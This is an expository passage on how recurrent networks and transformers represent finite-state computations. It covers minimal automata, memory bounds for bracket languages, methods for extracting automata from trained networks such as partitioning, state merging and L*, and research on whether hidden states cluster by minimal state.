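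There is one empty stack, two stacks of height one, four of height two, and so on up to 1,024 of height ten, for a total of 2,047. No two are equivalent, because the sequence of brackets that correctly closes one fails on any other. The minimal DFA has a state for each stack and one more for strings that have already broken a rule, so its diagram has 2,048 states and 8,192 arrows.

Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, the device needs at least 11 bits, and 11 are enough. It can store a single number N, starting at 1:

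- On an opening round bracket, replace N by 2N.
- On an opening square bracket, replace N by 2N + 1.
- On a closing bracket, check that the last binary digit of N is 0 for a round bracket or 1 for a square one, then delete that digit.
- On a mismatch, a closing bracket when N = 1, or an eleventh open bracket, set N to 0 and leave it there.

The device accepts when N = 1. On "([[", N becomes 2, then 5, then 11, which is 1011 in binary. The digits after the leading 1 list the open brackets in order, with 0 for "(" and 1 for "[". A closing square bracket then returns N to 5.

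These few rules produce every arrow in the diagram. The diagram has 2,048 separate nodes and does not show that "([" and "[[" have the same bracket on top, or that the same operation closes it in both cases. A reader could work out this regularity by studying the transitions, but it would still be a fact about the language, and a lookup table with one memory cell per state would satisfy it equally well.

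Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, study the general case of k bracket types and a maximum depth of m. They treat networks as generators, which must give every permitted next symbol at least some minimum probability and give every forbidden one less. To do this, a network must distinguish all k^m full stacks, so d units of p bits each must satisfy

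2^(dp) ≥ k^m, or d ≥ m · log₂(k) / p.

This bound holds however powerful the network's update rule is. Hewitt and colleagues then use two different stack mechanisms to construct networks that come within a constant factor of it.

The first construction, for a simple recurrent network, keeps the top of the stack in a fixed slot. An opening bracket shifts every entry one slot away from the top, and a closing bracket shifts them back. The network computes the two shifts in separate halves of its hidden state, and the incoming symbol clears the half that doesn't apply. The second construction uses an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it erases, writes and outputs. It keeps the bottom of the stack in a fixed slot and never moves an entry. An opening bracket fills the first free slot, and a closing bracket clears the last full one.

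With two bracket types and a depth of ten, the simple network needs 40 units and the LSTM needs 20. A general method for building DFAs into networks, which assigns a unit to each state, would need about 2,000. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of three, Hewitt and colleagues put that method at 10²⁰ units and their LSTM at 150.

The LSTM construction also shows why q must include everything the network carries forward. An LSTM carries forward two vectors, a cell state and an output vector usually called the hidden state. Here the cell state contains the whole stack, while the output vector contains only the top bracket, in a slot that indicates the depth. A probe of the output vector alone could not recover the brackets underneath.

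Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size their theory suggested, with up to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of three or five. After 20 million training symbols, the networks closed brackets with an error below one in ten thousand on test strings up to twice as long as those in training. With 128 types, there are about 34 billion possible stacks of five open brackets, so the training data can have included fewer than one in a thousand of them. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that their LSTMs are not simply learning "structureless DFA states".

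That seems right, since a table with independent entries would not help with a stack that never appeared in training. This evidence about mechanism could not have come from the minimal machine, which would be the same for a network that had somehow memorized every transition. It doesn't establish that the trained LSTMs use the particular stack that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand.

### What survives when the match is inexact

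The proof that q is well defined uses exact agreement on every string, but the lower bound needs much less. A network has at least n reachable hidden states if there are n prefixes and, for each pair of them, one continuation after which the network's outputs differ. Showing this takes at most n(n − 1) test strings. Moore's result on finite experiments does not rule out this kind of proof.

Even on a real computer, the halving network gives different outputs for the empty string and for 1, so it must have at least two hidden states. But after about 1,100 symbols, h is 0 for both even and odd prefixes. No function of h can then return the correct parity, so the map from hidden states to the two-state machine no longer exists.

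*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model assigns every string the same weight as a given probabilistic automaton does. The result is for models that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The proof relies on unlimited precision, which lets a network simulate any computer program.

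A network on real hardware has finitely many hidden states, so comparing it with a DFA is decidable in principle. But a hundred 32-bit units have 2³²⁰⁰ possible settings, far too many to enumerate. Special structure in a network may make a proof feasible. Otherwise researchers have to rely on tests, and a network can fall well short of the machine its task requires.

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to combine rearrangements of objects. In one task, each input is one of the twelve even permutations of four objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). After each input, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as all the inputs so far. The minimal machine for this task has twelve states, one for each permutation.

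A trained transformer gave the right answer only 24.98% of the time from the 17th to the 100th input. Each answer is one of twelve permutations, which fall into three classes of four, but the transformer's answer was in the right class 99.96% of the time. The class depends on how often each input has appeared, while the exact permutation also depends on the order of the inputs. Linear probes on the activations also recovered the class but were close to chance at identifying the permutation within it.

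The failed probes are stronger evidence here than in the circle example, because the outputs don't distinguish the four members of a class either. The twelve-state machine describes the task, but a three-state machine describes much better what this network does on long inputs.

Short tests can miss the problem. Zhang and Li trained a transformer for five million updates on a related task with all 24 permutations of four objects. It stayed at least 75% accurate up to the ninth input. On later inputs it still identified whether the combined permutation was even or odd with 99.67% accuracy, but it picked the correct one of the twelve permutations in that category at about chance level.

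### Where a transformer holds its state

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, do not carry a fixed-size hidden state from step to step. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer adds vectors called keys and values to a key-value cache, which the model can read when it processes later tokens. Because this cache grows with every token, *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a recurrent network with a hidden state of unlimited size.

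According to *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), the current cache across all layers and the new token fully determine the next cache, so the cache is an exact state. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) adds the final-layer vector for the latest token, from which the model computes its prediction. If h consists of the cache and this vector, the proof of the quotient map applies unchanged.

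But the map then reveals very little. The first layer's keys and values usually contain enough information to reconstruct the entire input, so no two prefixes lead to the same state. We can therefore map these states to the states of any DFA, even one unrelated to the transformer's behavior, by reconstructing the prefix and running the DFA on it. This new map also respects transitions. Only the agreement in outputs connects the DFA to the transformer, and we assumed that agreement at the start.

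A recurrent network of fixed size and precision has to reuse hidden states once it has processed enough different strings. If its behavior is exact, it can reuse a state only for equivalent prefixes, which limits what information it can discard. A transformer that keeps its whole context doesn't have to discard any information.

A transformer also doesn't have to hold the current minimal state in any single location. For running parity, each position can gather all the bits up to that point and compute the parity of their sum, without using the parity from the position before. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers can reproduce T steps of any finite automaton with far fewer than T layers. In the paper's experiments, standard training led to such shortcuts for a wide variety of automata.

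If a transformer does update a state token by token, each update combines the previous state with the new token in a deeper layer, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes. The state moves deeper with each update, where shallower layers cannot access it, so a probe at one fixed layer could find it after some tokens and miss it after others.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and then ask what is in one box. Linear probes at the last token before the answer predicted fairly well whether an object was in that box, with accuracy near 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). The accuracy of probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12).

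By the last token, the question has already specified a box, so the model may no longer need information about the others. The full stop after the last operation is a fairer place to probe, because the question could still be about any box and a minimal machine would have to track all seven. Tang and colleagues also probed there, with no better results. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question appears.

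The probes were linear, so they can't rule out a record of all the boxes in some other form. But the model's mistakes also suggest that it keeps no such record. When the text describes removing an object from a box, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere, instead of updating that one box. Tang and colleagues predicted new kinds of error from this mechanism and then found them in the model's answers.

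## How a machine is extracted and how much each method sees inside

An extraction method produces a table of states and transitions from a trained network. It can always run the network on chosen inputs and record the outputs. If it has access to the network's internals, it can also record the hidden state after every symbol. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, follow an earlier survey in sorting methods by whether they use the hidden states. "Compositional" methods build their rules from the hidden layer as a whole, while "pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box. But a method can rely heavily on hidden states and still return a machine that contains no information about them.

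### Cutting the hidden state into cells

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted machines by cutting the space of hidden states into cells. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the full procedure. For a network with N hidden units whose activations lie between 0 and 1, it goes as follows:

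1. Divide each unit's range into q equal intervals. This produces q^N cells.
2. Take the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state as the machine's start state.
3. From that hidden state, run the network for one step on each input symbol and note which cell it lands in. If the cell is new, add a state for it, which accepts if the output unit is above 0.5.
4. Do the same from each new state until no new cells appear.
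5. Minimize the resulting DFA.

The first four steps use the hidden states and need the output only to label states as accepting or rejecting. The last step works on the finished table and does not involve the network.

If a symbol takes two vectors in one cell to different cells, Omlin and Giles follow only the vector that reached the shared cell first. The machine is therefore always deterministic, even if a cell contains vectors that behave differently. Wang and colleagues replace the grid with k-means, which groups nearby vectors into a chosen number of clusters, and keep the transition they observe most often. Koul and colleagues, who study game-playing networks, train an extra network to make the hidden state discrete.

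Two parity networks from the previous section show how the result depends on the cells. Their activations lie between −1 and 1, so the intervals divide that range instead.

The circle network counts ones modulo 4 by moving between the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If q is 2 and zero belongs to the upper interval, (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a cell. The first 1 in the input then leads back to the start cell, and the procedure stops with a single state that always outputs "even". If q is 3, the four points lie in four different cells and the procedure recovers the modulo-4 counter.

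The halving network starts at h = 1, halves h at every step, and flips its sign whenever the input is a 1. With q = 4, the top cell runs from 0.5 to 1. A 0 takes h from 1 to 0.5, which is still in the top cell, so the extracted machine gets a loop on its start state. A 1 instead takes h from 1 to −0.5, and a second 1 takes it to 0.25, in the cell just above zero. The finished machine has three states and always gives the right parity, but the loop doesn't match the network, because after two 0s h is 0.25 and has left the top cell, while the machine is still in its start state.

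| Network | q | States before minimization | States after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1 (always "even") | 1 (always "even") |
| Circle | 3 | 4 | 2 (running parity) |
| Halving | 4 | 3 | 2 (running parity) |

The four states from the circle network correspond to four real hidden states. The third state from the halving network is partly real and partly an artifact, because the size of h records the length of the input but the cell boundary divides this record at an arbitrary point. Minimization removes both the real distinction and the artifact. It can't repair the one-state machine, because the cells used to build that machine had already lost the behavior.

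Giles and colleagues tested the method on a random ten-state DFA that they had deliberately not looked at. They trained networks with six or ten hidden units on 1,000 strings, and three of the four training runs succeeded. A ten-state minimized machine appeared for one ten-unit network at q = 2 and for the six-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4. At other values of q, the minimized machines were all different and usually very large. Giles and colleagues correctly guessed that the recurring machine was the right one. The networks misclassified a small fraction, usually less than 1%, of the 65,535 strings of length up to 15, while the extracted machine made no errors.

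A machine that is right where the network is wrong is a success for learning a grammar, but it does not reproduce the network's behavior. Omlin and Giles report a larger gap of the same kind. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on 1,000 strings from a ten-state DFA and extracted machines with q from 2 to 10. They discarded machines that misclassified any training string, then chose the smallest remaining machine for each network. On random strings of length 1,000, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time on average and the chosen machines 0.02% of the time, so the machines must have disagreed with their own networks on at least 4.5% of these strings.

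The other machines that fit the training data were wrong 4.41% of the time. Choosing the smallest clearly worked well for recovering the grammar, but Omlin and Giles did not choose it for its agreement with the network. They also show three different minimal machines from a single network, for q = 3, 6 and 8, all correct on every training string. Minimization therefore gives a unique result for each extracted table, but not for each network.

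### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use the network's outputs first and its hidden states later. They run the network on a few hundred short strings and record whether it accepts each prefix. They then build a prefix tree, a machine with one state per prefix. For the string ab, the tree has states for the empty string, a and ab. The tree reproduces the recorded outputs, but it has no loops and accepts nothing outside the sample.

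Each state in the tree also stores the hidden vector that the network reached after reading that state's prefix. Two states merge if they both accept or both reject and the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A merged state keeps the transitions of both originals, which creates loops and lets the machine process strings of any length. The last step is ordinary minimization.

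Merrill and Tsilivis mostly use κ = 0.01 with networks of 100 hidden units. This suits a saturated network, in which every unit is +1 or −1. Two saturated vectors that differ in one unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a threshold of 1 − κ = 0.99 merges only identical vectors. Trained networks are only approximately saturated, and Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version of the argument that allows for small deviations.

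A looser tolerance can change the extracted machine's behavior. For the language of ab repeated any number of times, κ = 0.5 produced a machine that accepts only the empty string. The strict setting produced a correct machine with many redundant states, and minimization reduced it to two states, not counting an error state. Similarity is not transitive, so the result can depend on the order in which states are merged, although Merrill and Tsilivis expect this to matter little when the tolerance is strict.

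They evaluated the method on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small regular languages over two symbols. With 300 strings per extraction, they recovered the correct minimal machine in all five runs for six of the languages and in three of five runs for the seventh.

Merrill and Tsilivis's networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the training data, but they kept training them for about twenty more. For six of the seven languages, the number of states after merging, but before minimization, tended to fall during this extra training. They suggest that the extra training merges redundant states inside the network. The minimized machines could not show this change, because the correct minimal machine stays the same throughout.

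The evidence is inconclusive because the minimized machines also shrank toward the correct size as training continued, so some of the early ones must have had the wrong behavior. Part of the decline in size before minimization may come from extraction errors becoming rarer.

### Learning from queries

L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a DFA through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a complete DFA is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string the DFA misclassifies. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav apply L\* to trained networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018).

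The device that accepts binary numbers divisible by three shows how L\* works. The algorithm keeps a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns. At first the only column is for the empty continuation, which gives the output right after each prefix. The device accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so these two prefixes need separate states. It also rejects 10, so L\* groups 10 with 1 and proposes a machine with two states. That machine wrongly accepts 101, which stands for five. With 101 as a counterexample, L\* adds a column for the continuation 1:

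| Prefix | Output after the prefix | Output after the prefix and then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | accept |
| 10 | reject | reject |

The rows for 1 and 10 now differ, and L\* proposes a three-state machine, which is correct.

L\* gives two prefixes separate states only if some continuation, appended to both, has already produced different outputs. Every machine it proposes is therefore minimal, with no redundant states. A device that tracked the remainder after division by six would produce the same table entries and the same three states.

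A membership query takes only one run of the network. An equivalence query would require checking infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to find counterexamples. They keep a rough partition of the hidden-state space, starting with a single cell, and explore it in parallel with the machine that L\* proposes.

Suppose the strings u and v lead the network into the same cell but lead the proposed machine to different states. The machine is minimal, so some continuation s separates those two states. Weiss and colleagues run the network on u and v, each followed by s. If either output contradicts the machine, they give L\* that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the cell was too coarse, and they train a classifier to split it.

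The method uses the hidden states to choose which strings to try, but it answers every question from the network's outputs. Wang and colleagues classify it as pedagogical, which is accurate for the result but not for the search, since the search uses the hidden states.

Redundant states in the network would produce the opposite mismatch, in which one state of the proposed machine corresponds to several cells. Weiss and colleagues say this is "not necessarily a problem", and their algorithm does nothing about it. At the end, the algorithm returns the machine from L\* and discards the partition. They considered returning the partition's machine instead but found that it was often less accurate.

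In 2018 this was a large practical improvement. Weiss and colleagues trained nine GRUs, a common type of gated recurrent network, on random ten-state DFAs with three input symbols. With a 30-second limit, they extracted machines that agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, even at length 1,000. Eight of the machines had ten or eleven states. When they tried the partitioning method on the same networks with q = 2, it was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states. Weiss and colleagues suspect that almost every hidden vector may have had its own cell, in which case the machine did little more than record the vectors visited.

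The ninth machine had 155 states. L\* proposes separate states only when the network's outputs distinguish them, so this network must have had at least 155 hidden states that lead to different outputs on the same further input. The network can't have learned the ten-state language exactly, despite near-perfect accuracy on its training and test strings.

The size of the machine can also depend on when the extraction stops. One network had learned to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters, a language that no DFA can accept if the nesting depth is unlimited. Each machine L\* produced was correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample increased this depth by one. The extraction reached a depth of eight before it found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

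Another network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as simple email addresses or not, but Weiss and colleagues quickly found that it accepted "25.net". L\* ran out of time on this network after producing a 134-state machine whose accuracy was close to chance, so they learned more about the network from the counterexamples than from the machine.

### Agreement after minimization

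Giles and colleagues noticed that every unminimized machine they extracted seemed unique, even among those with the same number of states. After minimization, many were identical, although they came from networks with different numbers of units and different initial weights. Giles and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned the grammar well, which is a reasonable inference because it concerns behavior.

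Extracting the same minimized automaton from different networks is not evidence that the networks work in the same way. If an extraction captures a network's behavior exactly, that behavior alone determines the minimized automaton, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Networks with the same behavior therefore yield the same automaton, whatever their internals. L\* builds this automaton directly, while partitioning and state merging produce it in a final minimization step.

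Any evidence about the internals is therefore in the machines before minimization, but differences between these machines may come from the networks or from the extraction settings. One way to tell which is to extract from the same network several times with different cells. The circle network gives four states for every q from 3 upward. The halving network gives two states at q = 2, three at q = 4 and six at q = 8, so none of these numbers is a property of the network. A distinction that persists when the cells change is a better candidate for something the network stores, although this doesn't show that the network uses it.

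### Kolen's two demonstrations

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that partitioning methods can find finite-state machines that are not there, because they group hidden vectors by position. Two nearby vectors may have different futures, which makes them different states in automata theory.

Kolen's first example is a network with three hidden units, hand-chosen weights and no input. Its output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He placed 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01 and let the network run. For the first few steps, all the points gave the same output. At the seventh step, the cloud of points straddled the boundary between A and B. After about 50 steps, it had spread over the whole attractor, the region where the network's states remain in the long run.

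In such a chaotic network, even a tiny cell contains vectors that later diverge, so the extracted machine looks nondeterministic. The conflict rule in Omlin and Giles's procedure would hide this problem, because it follows only one vector from each cell. Smaller cells delay the divergence but don't prevent it. If the output never settles into a repeating pattern, no finite machine can reproduce it, since a deterministic finite machine without input must eventually repeat itself.

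Kolen's other example, from work with Jordan Pollack that they called "the observers' paradox", is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. In the record, each run of r's is followed by a run of l's, and Kolen calls each such pair a sentence. Since the halves are equal, the two runs in a sentence differ in length by at most one.

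He then pools the sentences from many points that move at different speeds. The resulting language contains n r's followed by n l's for every n, as well as sentences in which one run is longer by one. No finite-state machine accepts exactly these sentences, because it would have to count arbitrarily many r's. The language is context-free, so a machine with a stack can recognize it.

If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the pooled sentences have three runs of nearly equal length. This language is context-sensitive but not context-free, so a single stack is no longer enough. The points move exactly as before, and Kolen concludes that the computational complexity lies in the observer's choices and not in the physical system.

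The conclusion is stronger than the example supports. A single point moving at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three. Any finite list of sentences is a regular language, and the unlimited counting comes from pooling many points. A trained network also has a readout fitted to the task, so an observer can't freely choose what counts as the network's behavior. The example is a more serious problem for partitioning, where the researcher chooses the cells and can interpret the extra states as part of the network's computation.

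Kolen's criticism applies when the extracted machine is supposed to explain the network. He accepts that it may not matter to someone who only wants a finite-state machine and will discard the network afterwards, which was more or less the situation of Giles and colleagues when they set out to identify an unknown grammar.

### Clusters in untrained networks

Partitioning works best if the hidden vectors form tight, well-separated clusters. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) shows that such clusters can appear without any training, although researchers who found them had often attributed them to learning. Kolen set the weights of a network with two hidden units at random and ran it on strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar. The hidden vectors formed clear clusters according to the last two symbols.

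In the Reber grammar, the last two symbols determine the current state. The clusters therefore matched the grammar's states even though the network had learned nothing.

Kolen's explanation is that each input symbol typically maps the whole state space into a smaller region. A single unit is enough to illustrate this. Let h start at 0 and let

h(t+1) = (h(t) + 2x(t)) / 3.

After a zero, h is at most 1/3, and after a one it is at least 2/3. Each of these intervals contains two smaller ones, one for each value of the preceding symbol, and these split in the same way for earlier symbols. The unit's states therefore form clusters at every scale, grouped by the most recent symbols, even though the unit is untrained.

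These clusters are useless for parity. A one followed by six zeros takes h to about 0.0009, and seven zeros leave it at 0. The two strings have opposite parity but end up almost at the same point, and adding more zeros to both brings them closer. A robust parity network needs a different arrangement, so clusters that match the minimal states are much better evidence that a network has learned parity than that it has learned the Reber grammar.

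The same shrinking can add states to an extracted machine. Machine B, the four-state parity machine from earlier, stores the last symbol as well as the parity. If a researcher extracted it from a trained network, the network might well separate its vectors by last symbol, but that separation could come from the architecture and play no part in computing parity. Running the same extraction on an untrained network with the same architecture would be a useful comparison.

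### When separate regions must exist

Casey's result that a robust network must mimic the minimal machine answers part of Kolen's criticism. It applies only if the network does the finite-state computation correctly on inputs of every length and continues to do so when small errors disturb its hidden state. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states formally how the region R(i) for each state i must then fit the machine's transition function δ:

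if h is in R(i), then f(h, a) is in R(δ(i, a)), for every symbol a.

The condition applies to every point of a region, whereas Omlin and Giles's procedure uses only one representative vector. It also permits chaos inside a region. For example, a parity network could have an extra unit that behaves chaotically but affects neither the parity unit nor the output. Nearby hidden states would then drift apart, as in Kolen's three-unit network, but the drift would never carry them from the even region into the odd one. Dividing up the chaotic unit's values would produce many states and apparent nondeterminism, while partitioning along the boundary between the regions would produce two states and no conflicts.

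Casey's 1996 paper included a corollary that networks with noisy hidden states can carry out only finite-state computations. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular* (Casey, 1998) fixed an error in the original proof.

Neither result guarantees that a given trained network meets the conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reply to Kolen with a large clustering experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained networks from ten random initial hidden states for each Tomita language. On average, 75% of extractions recovered the correct machine, and most of the failures occurred when the number of clusters was small. This shows that extraction often works and doesn't depend much on where a network starts before training. But they did not measure whether nearby hidden states of a trained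 network drift apart, which was Kolen's concern.

*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) tested more directly whether trained networks behave like finite-state machines. The networks had only two hidden units, so a fine grid could cover the state space. Blair and Pollack started with two sets of hidden states, accepting and rejecting, and kept splitting them according to where each symbol leads, much as in Moore's minimization method. They repeated this on 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 grids, because the number of states should level off as the grid gets finer if the network behaves like a finite-state machine, and keep growing if it doesn't.

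They trained one network on each of Tomita's seven original sets of strings, which are quite small. By the time the networks had learned all their training strings, five of the seven showed rapid growth in the number of states as the grid became finer. The network for the second language, for example, went from 341 states on the coarse grid to 881 on the fine one. With more training, two of the five settled into finite-state behavior, but the other three had not after 10,000 passes through the data. For these three, the test suggests that no finite machine would have described the network exactly, however well it fitted the training strings.

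A network could change to finite-state behavior very suddenly. The fourth language consists of the strings without three zeros in a row. After 371 passes through the data, the network for this language classified all its training strings correctly, but the analysis produced machines with up to 2,564 states. One pass later, the weights had moved by only 0.004, and the analysis ended with the correct four-state machine.

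Regions that satisfy the transition condition need not look like clusters. In the network for the fifth language, the hidden states were scattered, with no visible groups. The coarse grid gave 21 states and the fine grid gave seven, which Blair and Pollack take as a sign of finite-state behavior that only a high resolution can detect. The smallest machine for Tomita's training strings has four states. Since the splitting procedure keeps two hidden states apart only if their futures differ, the network had probably learned a different, seven-state language that also fitted those strings.

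## Do trained recurrent networks hold the minimal states?

Researchers can compare a network directly with its minimal machine by training the network on a language whose minimal DFA they already know. They run both on the same strings and label each hidden vector with the DFA's current state. The hidden states are finer than the minimal states if the network keeps vectors with the same label apart, as the modulo-4 counter does for parity, and coarser if vectors with different labels coincide. A network with exactly the right behavior can have finer states but not coarser ones, because it needs at least one hidden state for each state of the minimal machine.

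### From a tree to a finite machine

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) give the most detailed account of how redundant states arise. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on running parity, using every bit string up to length 10, and extracted a machine after each pass through the data. To extract it, they gave each string its own state, then merged states whose hidden vectors were almost identical.

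The initial weights were very small, so the first machines had few states and arbitrary outputs. As the network learned its training strings, the machine grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the machine was finite. The network's error then fell at all string lengths at once, and its loss went to zero even on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

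The average distance between the vectors never fell during training, so the merging was not just the result of all the vectors moving closer together. This is better evidence that training can merge redundant states inside a network than the shrinking unminimized machines that led Merrill and Tsilivis to suspect it.

All 103,460 pairs of merged strings agreed on every future output. This is not very surprising in an accurate network, because merging strings of opposite parity would have caused errors.

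The 2,046 strings of one to ten bits form about a million pairs with matching parity. If the count of mergers covers these strings in a single run, only about a tenth of those pairs merged. The final machine had far more than two states, and van Rossem and Saxe needed Hopcroft's algorithm to reduce it to the two-state parity table.

### Why hidden states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why hidden vectors merge even though the training loss does not reward merging. Suppose two strings have nearby hidden vectors and require the same output, and the network already gives the right output for one of them. Moving the other string's vector toward that one also moves its output toward the right answer. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error, can therefore pull the two vectors together.

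Their mathematical model considers two prefixes, u and v, whose hidden vectors are a distance d apart. The training data contain N continuations of each. The model lets gradient descent adjust the two vectors and the N output maps freely, and it approximates each map by a linear function near the vectors. Training then ends at a distance given by

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B² is proportional to N times the average squared difference between the outputs required after u and after v. The other quantity is

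A = d(0)² − N · r · s,

where d(0) is the initial distance, r is the learning rate of the hidden vectors divided by that of the output maps, and s measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to a change in the hidden vector.

If the required outputs differ on any continuation in the data, B is positive and the vectors stay apart. If the outputs always agree, B is zero, and the vectors merge only if A is not positive.

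Prefix length matters because of the small initial weights. With these weights, each step of the network shrinks the distance between two hidden vectors by an average factor G, which is less than 1. Long prefixes therefore start out closer together than short ones. For prefixes that agree on all outputs, the condition for a merger becomes roughly

C < N · G^(n−m),

where m is the length of the shorter prefix, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Here n is 0, because the training data include the output immediately after each prefix.

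Suppose G is 0.1. The strings 1 and 10 have 511 continuations in the training set (all strings of at most eight bits), so the right-hand side is about 5,000. Two strings of eight bits have only seven continuations, and the right-hand side is 700 million. If C lies between these two values, the long strings can merge while the short ones remain separate.

The condition also implies that more training data and smaller initial weights should make merging easier. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary. Networks on one side fitted their training data with a complete tree and performed at chance on test strings of length 100, while networks on the other side had finite machines and classified those strings perfectly.

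The model needs a small change to explain why the network builds a tree first. A long string passes through the same weights more often than a short one, so its hidden vector should move faster during training. Two vectors that will later merge can therefore move apart at first. In the experiment, this happened more often when the two strings differed more in length.

### Why redundant states remain

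A network can generalize to all lengths without merging its short prefixes, as this five-state parity machine shows:

| State | Strings that reach it | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the empty string | even | Z | U |
| Z | 0 | even | Even | Odd |
| U | 1 | odd | Odd | Even |
| Even | longer strings, even parity | even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | longer strings, odd parity | odd | Odd | Even |

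The first three states are left over from the tree. The machine passes through Start, then Z or U, and never returns to them. They are redundant because Start and Z have the same future outputs as Even, and U has the same future outputs as Odd.

Redundant states like these affect only the first few symbols of a string. But some of the longer matching pairs in the experiment also failed to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the vectors for these pairs never came close enough during training to attract each other. Their model covers only pairs that are already close, so it can't predict which long strings will stay apart. Some of these leftover states might be ones the network visits repeatedly, like the four states of the modulo-4 counter.

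Van Rossem and Saxe found similar patterns for random automata with up to seven states. Still, parity is an easy case, because the output after a prefix identifies its minimal state. In other tasks, two states may have the same output and differ only after further input. If the training data lack a continuation that separates them, the merger condition lets gradient descent merge them when they should stay separate.

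The model also leaves out noise, regularization and interactions among more than two vectors. The explanation gives good reason to expect redundant states after ordinary training, but no way to calculate how many.

### The clustering hypothesis

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, 2023) trained 1,416 networks on 59 languages to find out how common such patterns are. They were testing what they call the clustering hypothesis, the assumption that a trained network's hidden vectors form clusters of vectors with similar meanings. Here, two vectors have the same meaning if they correspond to the same state of the minimal machine.

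Most of the languages came from random machines with up to 12 states. The networks included simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and 1,350 of them reached at least 80% accuracy. For each of these, Muškardin and colleagues collected about 10,000 hidden vectors and labeled each one with its minimal state.

They first trained linear classifiers to predict the labels. Logistic regression separated the minimal states perfectly in 1,235 networks, or 91%. There were far more vectors than hidden units, so the separation was not simply a result of having many dimensions.

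They then applied clustering methods, which did not receive the labels. They counted a clustering as perfect if no cluster contained vectors from two minimal states, but several clusters could belong to the same state. With n minimal states, k-means gave these results:

| Number of clusters | Perfect clusterings out of 1,350 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| n | 49 | 4% |
| 2n | 209 | 15% |
| 4n | 432 | 32% |
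| 6n | 629 | 47% |
| 8n | 783 | 58% |

Even the first row may be an overestimate. With n − 1 clusters, k-means was still perfect 42 times. If all n states had been present, one cluster would have had to mix two of them, so the sampled strings must have missed at least one state in those cases, unless rounding hid a small error.

Muškardin and colleagues conclude that the networks learned non-minimal representations. That is plausible, but k-means alone can't establish it. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest cluster center, so it may split one wide region and merge two narrow ones. A network with exactly one region per minimal state could therefore still need many clusters.

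They also built automata from some of the perfect clusterings. All of these were larger than the minimal machine, and minimization reduced them to it, which confirms that the clusters were compatible with the right transitions. But an automaton built from 4n clusters will usually have more than n states, whether or not the network itself has redundant states.

Very fine clusterings can also succeed trivially, because a cluster with only one vector can't mix two states. Mean shift, which looks for dense regions and chooses the number of clusters itself, was perfect for 1,331 networks at its finest setting. It beat logistic regression, which had the labels. But it sometimes divided about 2,500 vectors into more than 1,400 clusters, and Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their support for the hypothesis. The k-means result at 8n is more meaningful because it used only 67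 clusters on average for about 10,000 vectors.

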